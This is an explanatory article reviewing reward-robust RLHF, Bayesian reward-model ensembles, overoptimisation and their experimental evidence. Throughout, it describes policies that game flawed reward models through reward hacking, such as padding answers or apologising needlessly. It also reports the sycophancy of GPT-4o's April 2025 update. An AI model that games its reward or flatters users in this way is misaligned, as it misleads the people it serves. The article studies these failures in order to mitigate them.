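# Reward-Robust RLHF: hedging against imperfect reward models with Bayesian ensembles

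## Why does training on a learned reward go wrong?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Annotators compare pairs of responses, a second model learns from their choices to score responses, and the language model then trains to score highly. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF as one part of a longer process, in which developers also train the model to imitate good answers and, for tasks such as mathematics and coding, train it on rewards that a program can check. No program can check tone or helpfulness, so developers usually rely on a learned score for these.

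The reward model's score is only an estimate, and a language model trained hard against it can get worse while its score goes up. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), Yan, Lou and colleagues at Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company Baichuan AI proposed reward-robust RLHF, a method for training on a score that contains errors. They changed one part of the standard procedure, the quantity that training maximises.

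### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts from a reference model, π₀, that can already follow instructions. This model typically produces two responses to a prompt x, and an annotator marks the better one, a⁺, and the worse one, a⁻. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such comparisons. Asked who South Africa's president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second answer.

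The reward model learns from these choices. It is usually a pretrained language model with a small new output layer, called a head, that turns a prompt and a response into a single number r(x, a). The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links the numbers to the choices:

P(a⁺ preferred to a⁻) = σ(r(x, a⁺) − r(x, a⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible by minimising the loss −log σ(r(x, a⁺) − r(x, a⁻)), summed over all pairs. The loss is close to zero for a confident correct ranking and large for a confident wrong one. It depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every response would leave it unchanged.

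The language model in training, called the policy π, starts as a copy of the reference model. Its objective is

E[r(x, a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is the KL penalty for departing from the reference model, with its strength set by the weight β. Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that the reference model would rarely produce. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm, repeatedly samples responses, scores them and makes the higher-scoring ones more probable, while limiting how much each update can change the policy.

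### How the score comes apart from quality

The true reward is the score that people's real preferences would give, and nobody observes it directly. Misspecification is a systematic gap between the reward model's scores and the true reward. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward model, without improving the quality of its outputs. Overoptimisation is the stage of training when the score keeps rising but the true reward falls.

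*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Lambert reports that other reward models have favoured long and confident answers, or rare tokens repeated for no reason. His best-known example is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model praised a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. Preference data that overvalue supportive answers can reinforce this flattery. Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns higher scores even on new prompts, but the score measures the wrong thing.

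A reward model can be accurate on average and still cause training to go wrong. Suppose it scores 999 responses in a thousand correctly and badly overrates the last one. Its average error is tiny, but a policy that maximises the score will learn to produce the overrated response. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that accuracy on held-out comparisons cannot guarantee good results after training. The reward model also has to be reliable on the responses that optimisation favours.

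Some of the errors come from the labels. Yan and colleagues had two groups judge 209 items, each a prompt with two responses from the model Baichuan2-13B. One group was made up of trained in-house experts, and the other was hired from the general public. Each annotator could rate the first response as better, worse or equal. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the items and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. With ties excluded, agreement rose to 77%.

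The researchers then tried GPT-4 as an annotator on 85 items, where it agreed with the experts 64% of the time. They present this as a drop from 70%, but the two rates are not comparable because the team chose the 85 items with a focus on cases where the two human groups disagreed. Other figures from the same test allow a fairer comparison. GPT-4 matched the outside annotators on 44% of the items, and the experts differed from both on 9%, so the experts and outside annotators must have agreed on between 62% and 71%. That is about as often as the experts agreed with GPT-4, and surprisingly high for a sample chosen for disagreement. The study is good evidence that annotators disagree, but it does not provide any that GPT-4 is the worse annotator.

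Even with perfect labels, a reward model can go wrong because its training data covers too few of the possible comparisons. Yan and colleagues built a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, in which an ideal annotator compares the right response to each prompt with two random wrong ones, so five of the seven wrong responses never appear in the data for that prompt. The resulting reward model was far from correct, and so was the policy trained on it. They attribute the errors to the missing comparisons and to disturbances in training. Real language has far more prompts and responses than any dataset can cover.

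Training the policy then makes coverage worse. The annotators compared responses from the reference model, and as the policy changes, its responses look less and less like those. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this drift can keep RLHF from reaching the best policy even with unlimited data. They assume that the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly. The reward model that best fits the responses in the training data is then generally not the one that best fits the changed policy's responses. To correct for this, they retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, with more weight on pairs that the current policy is likely to produce.

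### Measuring the damage

Tracking the true reward through a training run takes a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 synthetic comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised responses against these smaller models. Since the gold model could score any response, they could track the "true" reward throughout optimisation.

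The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the score from the smaller model kept rising. Under PPO, with d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed the curve d · (A − B · log d), where A and B are fitted constants. Larger reward models had a smaller B, so the decline set in later. More comparisons helped too, though with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty worked like stopping early: it ended the climb sooner and bought no extra gold reward at a given divergence. (Gao and colleagues warned that this last result might depend on their settings.)

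They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model can learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy then writes answers far longer than is helpful. Their design leaves out the gap between what annotators mark as better and what people actually want, so it may well understate the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds the pattern remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

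Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) provides one. With M comparisons and a budget K for divergence from the reference model, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K). The budget should therefore grow in step with log M. A smaller budget forgoes gains the data could support, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. More data also helps only slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%.

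Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. The law fitted well, even when random noise had changed a third of the labels. It fitted clearly better than growth in proportion to M or √M, but plain log M fitted nearly as well, and for the smallest reward model the tests could not distinguish the two. The experiments only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, without training a policy, and used no human labels, so the rule about the budget is still a prediction for PPO.

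### What developers can do about it

Developers can build a better reward model, keep the policy close to the reference model, or make the training objective account for uncertainty about the reward.

Improving the reward model helps. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *RRM*, worked on reward models that give credit for length or format regardless of the prompt. They augmented the training data to remove these false cues, which raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, from 80.61% to 84.15%. Policies trained with the improved model also raised their win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot comparison that corrects for length, from 33.46% to 52.49%. But the improved reward model still got about one test case in six wrong, which leaves many errors for a policy to exploit.

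The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model but doesn't correct the faulty score. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use the penalty in 2026. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a last-resort hedge, which limits the damage only by limiting how far the policy may move. The same paper notes that some recent large-scale training runs drop the penalty. However, those runs trained models to reason, and at least one used rule-based rewards, so it had no learned reward model to exploit.

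Disagreement among several reward models can show where they are unreliable. If they score the same response very differently, some of them must be wrong about it. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained a group of reward models, called an ensemble, and compared three rules for combining their scores into one reward. The table applies these rules to two invented responses. Four of five reward models give response A a score of 2 and the fifth gives it 7, while all five give response B a score of 2.5.

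| Rule | Response A | Response B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the scores | 3 | 2.5 | A |
| Minimum of the scores | 2 | 2.5 | B |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 | 2.5 | B |

Averaging the scores still lets one reward model that overrates a response pull the policy towards it. Taking the minimum score prevents this as long as at least one model in the ensemble does not overrate the response. The third rule penalizes disagreement between the models, and the developer has to choose how strongly.

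Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They trained an ensemble of five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. In half of the comparison, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They first tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The minimum and variance rules showed no overoptimisation in this test, while the mean rule did with noisy labels. All three rules beat a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

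Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The two cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01), which did not notably reduce performance. Eliminating it with a single reward model required a penalty twenty times as large and produced a markedly worse policy. On noisy labels, disagreement within the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold during training when the reward was the ensemble's mean, but only about 20% under the variance rule. This fits the idea that the mean lets a policy move towards responses that only some of the reward models overrate.

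These were small models, and the judge was again a gold model. The five reward models also shared their data and pretrained starting point, and an error that all five make produces no disagreement to act on. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that using the minimum score can be so cautious that it limits performance. Yan and colleagues raise the same objection to optimizing only for the worst case, and their objective is a weighted combination of the lowest score and a best estimate of the reward.

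## How does the method combine a best guess with a worst case?

Reward-robust RLHF replaces the unobservable true reward with two things. The nominal reward r̂ is the single best estimate. The uncertainty set is a collection of reward functions, any of which might be correct. Yan and colleagues judge a policy π by both:

J_perform(π) = E[r̂(x, a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

J_robust(π) = min over r in the uncertainty set of { E[r(x, a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) }

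J_λ(π) = λ · J_perform(π) + (1 − λ) · J_robust(π)

J_perform is the ordinary RLHF objective. J_robust is the same objective under whichever reward function in the set gives the policy its lowest average score. Training maximises J_λ, a weighted average of the two, with weight λ on J_perform and 1 − λ on J_robust. At λ = 1 the method is standard RLHF, and at λ = 0 it optimises only for the worst case. The KL penalty is the same under every reward function, so λ affects only the reward term.

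### An older compromise

The weighted sum comes from Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*. A Markov decision process is a standard model of sequential decisions, in which an agent's action at each step brings a reward and leads to a new state. Xu and Mannor studied agents that know the rewards only within bounds. Earlier robust methods maximised the worst case within those bounds and gave the best estimate no special status. Xu and Mannor gave the best estimate a weight of λ and the worst case a weight of 1 − λ.

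Xu and Mannor tried this on the problem of when to replace a machine that wears out. At each stage the operator either replaces the machine at a known cost or keeps running it. The running cost rises with wear, and the operator knows it only within a range that also widens with wear. For each policy, they drew the running costs at random 300 times. Policies based mainly on the best estimates did well on average cost but worse on measures that heavily penalised very expensive runs, even though the best estimates were exactly right on average.

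Text generation fits the same framework. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Appending that token fully determines the new state, so only the rewards are uncertain, which is the easier case in Xu and Mannor's analysis. When the transitions between states are uncertain too, the best policy may depend on how the agent reached its current state, which can make the problem intractable.

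Xu and Mannor's original algorithm uses linear programming to find the best policies for every λ at once, so a decision-maker can compare all the trade-offs before choosing one. Nobody can do this for a language model with billions of parameters, so Yan and colleagues have to fix λ before training and do a separate training run for each value they try.

Their four reasons for not using the worst case alone closely follow Xu and Mannor's:

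- The resulting policy can be so cautious that it performs only moderately well under every reward function.
- Its quality depends heavily on the choice of uncertainty set, which is difficult to get right for language models.
- If the nominal reward is close to the true reward, performance on it is useful evidence about true performance.
- Maximising one measure often lowers the other, while accepting a little less of each can give a good balance.

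*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) provides some independent evidence for the first reason. It combined the scores of five reward models in several ways, and the minimum did worse than the mean, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation. The second reason also counts against the combined objective, though less strongly, because a badly chosen uncertainty set still affects the part with weight 1 − λ. The third reason holds only while the nominal reward is accurate, which becomes less likely as the policy drifts.

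### Building the reward model

Yan and colleagues get both the nominal reward and the uncertainty set from one network, Bayesian Reward Model Ensembles (BRME), which they build in two stages. It has five heads on a shared base model, so it takes much less compute to train and run than five separate reward models.

In the first stage they train an ordinary reward model with one head, using the Bradley–Terry loss. In the second they train the five heads. They shuffle the comparisons and assign each one at random to a single head, so that each head trains on about a fifth of the data. For every response a head gives two numbers, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Together these describe a bell curve of possible rewards, from which training draws a sample:

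r = μ + εσ, where ε is a random number from a standard normal distribution.

Writing the sample this way, a technique called reparameterisation, keeps the randomness in ε. Gradient descent can then adjust μ and σ as it would any other outputs. The loss for one comparison is

[r(x, a⁺) − α(p̂ − ½)]² + [r(x, a⁻) + α(p̂ − ½)]².

Here p̂ is the first-stage model's probability that a⁺ beats a⁻, and α is a constant that sets the scale. If α is 4 and the first-stage model scores a⁺ one point higher than a⁻, p̂ is 0.73 and the targets are 0.92 for a⁺ and −0.92 for a⁻. A three-point lead gives targets of 1.81 and −1.81. With α at 4, the targets stay between −2 and 2 however large the lead is.

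Yan and colleagues took this type of loss from *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), which uses no reward model at this step. Instead, the change in the policy's own log-probability of a response, multiplied by a constant, is fitted to a winning probability minus ½.

The common target matters because the method compares scores from different heads. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, so a minimum over several models trained with that loss is meaningless, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out. Suppose one model scores two responses 5 and 4, and another scores them 1 and 0. Both give the same difference in quality, but the minimum always comes from the second model. If that model now scores the weaker response three points too high, its score of 3 is still below the first model's 4, so the minimum is the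 inflated score.

These offsets can be large. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) tested ten reward models trained under identical conditions. On a scale from 1 to 20, the median variance of the preferred response's score ranged from 3.81 to 5.14 across four sets of prompts. The variance of the gap between the preferred and rejected responses was smaller, with a mean of 2.37 on chat prompts and 0.09 on reasoning prompts. If a model's errors on the two responses were independent, the variance of the gap would be about twice that of a single score. Much of the disagreement among the models therefore seems to come from offsets that cancel out in a comparison.

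Eisenstein and colleagues deal with the problem by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. BRME's two targets always sum to zero, which has a similar effect. For every head, zero means halfway between the two responses in a comparison. This only roughly aligns the heads' scores, because a response's target depends on the response it is compared with. The same answer gets a positive target against a weak alternative and a negative one against a strong one, and the five heads train on different comparisons.

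The target also makes all five heads depend on the first-stage model. Swapping a⁺ and a⁻ leaves the second-stage loss unchanged, so the formula doesn't use the annotator's preference. If the first-stage model gives the worse response a 90% chance of winning, the head that trains on that comparison learns to score the worse response higher. The heads can differ because they train on different comparisons, but none of them learns directly from the human judgements. A systematic error in the first-stage model is therefore likely to appear in all five heads, and taking the minimum of their scores cannot remove it.

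### A worked example

BRME scores a new response with all five heads. The nominal reward is the mean from the head with the smallest σ, and the worst-case reward is the lowest score from any head. The table uses invented means for two responses to the same prompt, with λ = 0.4. Head 1 has the smallest σ for both responses.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 (most confident) | 1.8 | 1.0 |
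| Head 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Head 3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Head 4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Head 5 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| Nominal reward | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Plain mean of the heads | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Worst-case reward | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| Hedged score | 0.4 × 1.8 + 0.6 × (−0.2) = 0.60 | 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94 |

Response A has the higher nominal reward and a slightly higher plain mean, but Response B has the higher hedged score because all five heads rate it about equally well.

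The hedged score is the nominal reward minus a penalty of (1 − λ) times the gap between the nominal reward and the lowest score. At λ = 0.4, response A loses 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.2 points and response B loses 0.06. Unlike the variance rule of Coste and colleagues, this penalty depends only on the most confident head and the lowest-scoring one. If head 5 is wrong about response A, its error alone is enough to steer the policy away from a better answer. The ranking also depends on λ, since B scores higher at any value below about 0.58, but at λ = 0.6 A scores higher, by 1.00 to 0.96.

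### One worst head, or one for each response?

The example takes the lowest score separately for each response. The formula for J_robust first averages each reward function's scores over all prompts and responses, then takes the lowest average. The two methods can give different results.

Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often. One head scores them 2 and 0, and the other scores them 0 and 2. The formula averages each head's scores before taking the minimum, so the worst case is 1. Taking the minimum for each response first would give 0 both times, and an average of 0.

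This can change which policy is best. For example, both heads might score a third response at 0.5. Ignoring the KL penalty, an even mix of the first two responses scores 1 under the formula, so it beats always giving the third, which scores 0.5. If the minimum is taken for each response instead, the mix scores 0 and always giving the third is better. The rankings differ because the formula lets a head's high score on one response offset its low score on another.

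Yan and colleagues seem to have used the minimum for each response in their experiments. They describe training on the "minimum reward" and argue that choosing it narrows the range of rewards, which describes an operation on individual scores. Taking the minimum for each response is also easier to combine with PPO, which needs a reward for each response. To follow the formula, they would have needed to average each head's scores over many prompts and then use the lowest-scoring head for all of them. If this reading is right, the method they tested was more pessimistic than their formula at every λ below 1.

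The difference didn't arise for Xu and Mannor because they assumed that the uncertainty in one state is independent of the uncertainty in every other. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls such an uncertainty set s-rectangular. It contains every combination of the possibilities for the separate states, so the worst reward function combines the worst possibility in each state. The five heads are five complete reward functions, and they don't form an s-rectangular set because no function in the set follows head 1 on one prompt and head 4 on the next. Taking the minimum for each response adds all such combinations to the set, and even allows a different head for each response to the same prompt.

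*Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) proves that when the standard step-by-step method treats a linked set of reward functions as rectangular, it solves the problem for the smallest rectangular set that contains the original. With many states, this set can be much larger than the original, and the resulting policy can be far too cautious. The paper also analyses sets of all reward functions within a fixed distance of the nominal one. For these sets, the worst-case return equals the nominal return minus a penalty that is generally larger when the policy concentrates on a few states and actions. A robust policy therefore tends to spread its choices, like the even mix in the example.

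RLHF can minimise over whole reward functions. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) does so by letting the weights of the reward model's final layer vary within a confidence region. The paper proves that this method is less conservative than penalising each response for its own uncertainty. When the two were compared using the same uncertainty estimates, the paper's method won 36% of dialogues and lost 24.5%, and won 67% of summaries and lost 30%. However, it also had a set of good reference answers to beat. On summaries, the version with these answers beat the version without them by 74% to 17%, so they may account for much of the advantage.

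### What σ measures

BRME uses σ to decide which head supplies the nominal reward, so it matters whether a small σ really indicates a reliable score. The loss gives reason for doubt. For one response with target t, the squared error of the sampled reward is

(μ + εσ − t)² = (μ − t)² + 2εσ(μ − t) + ε²σ².

Since ε averages 0 and ε² averages 1, the expected loss is

(μ − t)² + σ².

The second term is smallest at σ = 0 for any μ, so training pushes σ towards zero on every input, even where the mean is badly wrong. Suppose a head's mean misses its target by 1.5 and its σ is 0.5. The expected loss is 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. Lowering σ to 0.1 reduces the loss to 2.26, although the mean is still off by 1.5.

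Yan and colleagues derive the same downward pressure on σ and interpret its decline during training as the head's growing confidence. Several of the same researchers examined this type of loss in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024), published a month later. They found that σ falls for all training examples and in practice shrinks to around 0.01. They interpret σ as a sign of how familiar an input is to the model, and accept that it is worse at capturing the variation in human preferences. For their studies of uncertainty, they switched to maximum likelihood, which adjusts the bell curve to make the observed scores as probable as possible. With that loss, a head whose predictions are consistently off by about 1.5 does best with a σ of about 1.5.

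The sampling can still help by adding noise during training. On one base model, Lou and colleagues' reward model scored 89.9 on RewardBench with the squared-error loss, against 88.3 with no sampling and 87.6 with maximum likelihood. They suggest that the noise makes the reward model more robust when it ranks responses. These results support training with σ, but they don't show that σ is a trustworthy measure of reliability.

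σ is informative only if training lowers it more on some inputs than on others. Training lowers σ directly only on the inputs a head trains on, and the reduction may carry over only partly to unfamiliar responses. Because the heads train on different comparisons, the head with the most relevant examples might then have the smallest σ, making it a sensible choice for the nominal reward. But no term in the loss favors a large σ on unfamiliar inputs, and a head can also reduce σ everywhere, for instance by lowering a constant in its output layer. If one head does this faster than the others, it will have the smallest σ on almost every response, regardless of its accuracy.

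Noisy or conflicting labels, the source of aleatoric uncertainty, do not raise σ either. They tend to bring the first-stage probability p̂ closer to ½, which moves the targets towards zero. A response that annotators disagree about therefore gets a middling score, with no sign of the disagreement.

Although BRME is called Bayesian, its σ is not the spread of a Bayesian posterior. A posterior comes from updating a prior distribution over reward functions according to how well each function explains the comparisons. Its spread measures the uncertainty that remains, so it is wide where evidence is scarce. BRME's second stage has neither a prior nor a likelihood, and its ideal σ is zero for any amount of data. Training again on the same comparisons shrinks σ without any new evidence.

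Other designs train the spread to respond to errors. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also gives each response a mean and a standard deviation, but trains them by maximising the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over the whole bell curve. This tends to narrow the curve when the model ranks a pair correctly and widen it when the ranking is wrong. Under the stricter standard in *RewardUQ* (2026), a reward model should give upper and lower bounds that are statistically calibrated to the true preference probabilities. BRME's loss does not train σ to meet this standard.

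A poor σ would weaken only the nominal reward, which would become the mean from an arbitrary head if σ carried no information. The worst-case term would still penalise responses on which the heads disagree, because it uses the lowest of the five means, which does not depend on σ.

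## What did the authors' experiments show?

Yan and colleagues knew the right response to every prompt in their toy problem, so they could check whether the policy had learned it. Training on a single reward model led the policy to wrong responses. When they added three more reward models and trained with λ = 0.4, they recovered the best policy.

The toy problem suits a method that uses the lowest score. Every comparison includes the right response, so the data strongly support a high score for it. Most wrong responses to a given prompt are missing from the data, so their scores are largely accidental and likely to differ between models. If each of four models had an independent one-in-five chance of overrating a wrong response, all four would overrate it less than 0.2% of the time, but the five heads of BRME are less independent than this.

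### Six training runs

For the main experiment, Yan and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, both as the starting policy and as the base of the five-headed reward model. The comparisons came from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, two public preference datasets. PPO used prompts from both datasets and about 128,500 more from an internal collection. The researchers ran PPO for 800 steps at each of six evenly spaced values of λ from 0 to 1.

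They then tested the policies on 12 benchmarks, which give 16 scores. The benchmarks include school science questions (ARC), grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), logical inference (ANLI), general knowledge (MMLU) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Fifteen of the scores are accuracies, and the other is from EQ-Bench, in which a model rates the emotions of characters in a dialogue.

These benchmarks are a poor measure of alignment with human preferences. Most are multiple-choice tests, so a policy that learned to pad its answers or apologise needlessly could still do well on them. No human raters compared the trained policies' responses.

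The run at λ = 1 is also an unusual version of standard RLHF, because BRME's nominal reward can come from different heads for different responses. An ordinary reward model uses one head trained on all the comparisons.

Yan and colleagues report that λ = 0.4 beat λ = 1 by 0.99% after 200 steps and 2.42% after 800, while λ = 0.6 beat it by 1.40% and 2.03%. The first version of their preprint gave a gain of about 4%. The newer figures are relative gains. Dividing each gap in accuracy by the starting model's score, then averaging over the 15 accuracy benchmarks, reproduces all four to within 0.01 percentage points.

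The gain looks smaller in plain averages. The table gives the mean of the 15 accuracies in per cent, recomputed from the published scores. The starting model's mean is 62.8.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 200 steps | 63.1 | 63.1 | 63.4 | 63.6 | 63.2 | 62.8 |
| After 800 steps | 64.0 | 64.0 | 64.1 | 63.9 | 63.7 | 63.0 |

After 800 steps, the policy trained at λ = 0.4 is about one percentage point ahead of standard RLHF and scores higher on 14 of the 16 measures.

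The case for mixing the two rewards is weaker. At 200 steps, the mixtures at λ = 0.4 and 0.6 do better than the pure worst case, but by 800 steps the difference has almost gone. The pure worst case and λ = 0.4 then each do better on seven of the 16 measures and tie on two. The pure worst case also equals or beats standard RLHF on all 16. Yan and colleagues had warned that optimising only for the worst case could make a policy too cautious, but these scores show little sign of it.

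Much of the gain comes from GSM8K. At 800 steps, GSM8K accuracy is 36.2% at λ = 0.4 and 31.5% at λ = 1. Because the starting score is only 33.2%, this gap counts as a relative gain of 14.4%. Without GSM8K, the reported gains of 2.42% and 2.03% would fall to about 1.6% and 1.1%.

The starting score is oddly low. Meta reported 79.6% for the same model when the prompt included eight worked examples. The test here may have marked many correct answers wrong because they were not in the expected format. If so, some of the gain could come from better formatting.

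### How much could be chance?

Yan and colleagues report one result for each λ and give no error bars. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points from the choice of problems alone. The 4.8-point gap is probably too large to be explained by the choice of problems, but it could still be due to chance in training, since PPO results can vary with the random seed.

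The six runs offer some evidence that using the minimum helps. All five runs that used it finished above the one that did not (λ = 1), and the four with λ at 0.6 or below finished within 0.2 points of one another. But even if λ had no effect, the λ = 1 run would come last about one time in six.

Yan and colleagues attribute the results to standard RLHF overfitting to a faulty reward. Between steps 200 and 800, its scores do fall on four of the 16 measures, including GSM8K and the first part of ANLI, but they rise on 11 and stay level on one. It trails the other policies at step 800 mostly because it improved less, and there is little sign of a general decline.

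The authors also say that λ = 0.4 and 0.6 reduce the accuracy loss that standard RLHF causes on MMLU, but their scores contradict this. The starting model gets 63.81%, standard RLHF 63.59%, and both mixtures 63.52%.

The EQ-Bench results have a more basic problem, which is that the same starting model scores 61.68 in the 200-step results and 64.90 in the 800-step results. Standard RLHF's final score of 62.37 is slightly better than the starting model or clearly worse, depending on which figure is used. The 3.2-point discrepancy is also larger than the final gap of 2.9 points between λ = 0.4 and λ = 1.

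At 200 steps, standard RLHF has the same score as the starting model on four of the accuracy benchmarks and, to three decimal places, on EQ-Bench. Either the policy had barely changed or someone copied some of the figures by mistake. If the policy had barely changed, we can't infer anything about overoptimisation from its deficit at that point.

### Minimum, maximum and mean

In a separate experiment, Yan and colleagues ran PPO for 1,000 steps with the lowest of the five heads' scores as the reward, and again with the highest. Using the lowest score gave better results on 12 of the 16 measures and using the highest on three, with one tie. On some tasks, including ARC and PIQA (a test of physical common sense), the model trained with the highest score improved faster at first. Later its performance generally declined, while the model trained with the lowest score kept improving more steadily.

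Training on the mean of the heads gave results between the two, and performance also tended to decline after 800 steps. This comparison is important because averaging is the simplest way to use an ensemble. The researchers report that λ = 0.6 beat the mean on most of the datasets where PPO had a significant effect. Restricting the comparison to those datasets weakens the result, because it excludes datasets based on how the experiments turned out.

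They also compared BRME's nominal reward with an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. BRME picked the preferred response 75.6% of the time, against 74.5% for the ordinary model, with the largest gap in maths (77.1% against 75.3%). BRME also produced a wider gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses, and they report that training with it was smoother and gave better final policies.

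A 1.1-point lead in accuracy is weak evidence of which model will train the better policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training can be extremely slow when a reward model gives a policy's responses very similar scores, even if it ranks them perfectly. So a less accurate model whose scores vary more can produce a better policy. BRME's wider spread of scores might therefore matter more than its accuracy.

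### Is it better to score too low?

Yan and colleagues conclude from comparing the minimum and maximum that scoring too low does less harm than scoring too high. To check that their method scores too low, they compared BRME's rewards with UltraFeedback's scores, which they treated as approximately correct. Single heads scored too high about as often as too low, while the minimum across heads usually scored too low.

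Taking a minimum almost guarantees that result. If five independent heads each score too high half the time, all five do so in only one case in 32. The comparison confirms that taking the minimum lowers the scores, but it does not test whether lower scores help.

Lowering every score equally cannot help, because it leaves the best policy unchanged. For the RLHF objective, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the best policy as

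π*(a|x) = π₀(a|x) · exp(r(x, a)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Subtracting a constant c from every reward multiplies each exponential by exp(−c/β). Z(x) shrinks by the same factor, so the two changes cancel. As *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) shows, the constant can even differ from one prompt to another.

In practice PPO may need time to adjust to such a shift. It uses a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and reinforces a response according to how far the reward exceeds the prediction. Yan and colleagues start the critic from their single-headed reward model, so its first predictions could be too high for a policy trained on the minimum. The shift no longer matters once the critic has learned the new reward level.

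Scoring some responses too low relative to others does matter, but the researchers have a better argument here. They point out that a prompt often has several good responses, so a policy that misses one can still find another, while an overrated bad response can lead the policy to produce worse responses.

The formula for the best policy supports this. Suppose the reference model gives ten responses equally often and β is 1. If all ten are equally good but the reward model scores one three points too low, that response's share falls from 10% to about 0.6%. The other nine are given more often, so quality doesn't drop. If instead nine are good and the reward model scores the one bad response three points above them, the bad response's share rises to 69%.

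Training on the minimum of the heads' scores penalises responses the heads disagree about, and training on the maximum rewards them. If the scores for a response follow a bell curve, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean and the highest is 1.16 above it. This would explain why the minimum did best and the maximum worst, if the heads tend to disagree about overrated responses. That explanation is more plausible than a benefit from low scores in general.

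### Random rewards

Yan and colleagues also argue for the minimum from the extreme case where the reward model's scores are random. They begin with a lemma for when every response gets the same reward. A perfect critic predicts that reward exactly, so no response does better or worse than predicted, and PPO gets no signal to change the policy. A real critic makes errors early in training, and the policy may drift, but Yan and colleagues expect the KL penalty to eventually pull it back towards the reference model.

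They then argue that taking the minimum narrows the range of rewards and so brings training closer to this harmless case. To test this, they replaced each head's score with a random draw from a standard normal distribution and ran PPO for 200 steps. Performance fell on nearly all the benchmarks. It fell most with ordinary random rewards, less with the minimum of the random rewards, and least in a control run where every reward was zero.

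The order fits their argument, but the same argument supports averaging even more strongly. Random rewards favour no response in the long run, so they move the policy only through chance differences, and smaller differences should do less damage. The standard deviation is 1 for a single random score, 0.67 for the minimum of five independent scores, and 0.45 for their mean. The maximum has the same standard deviation as the minimum, so the argument supports both equally, even though the maximum did worst when the researchers trained on real scores. Testing the mean and the maximum too would have shown whether the minimum has any special advantage under random rewards.

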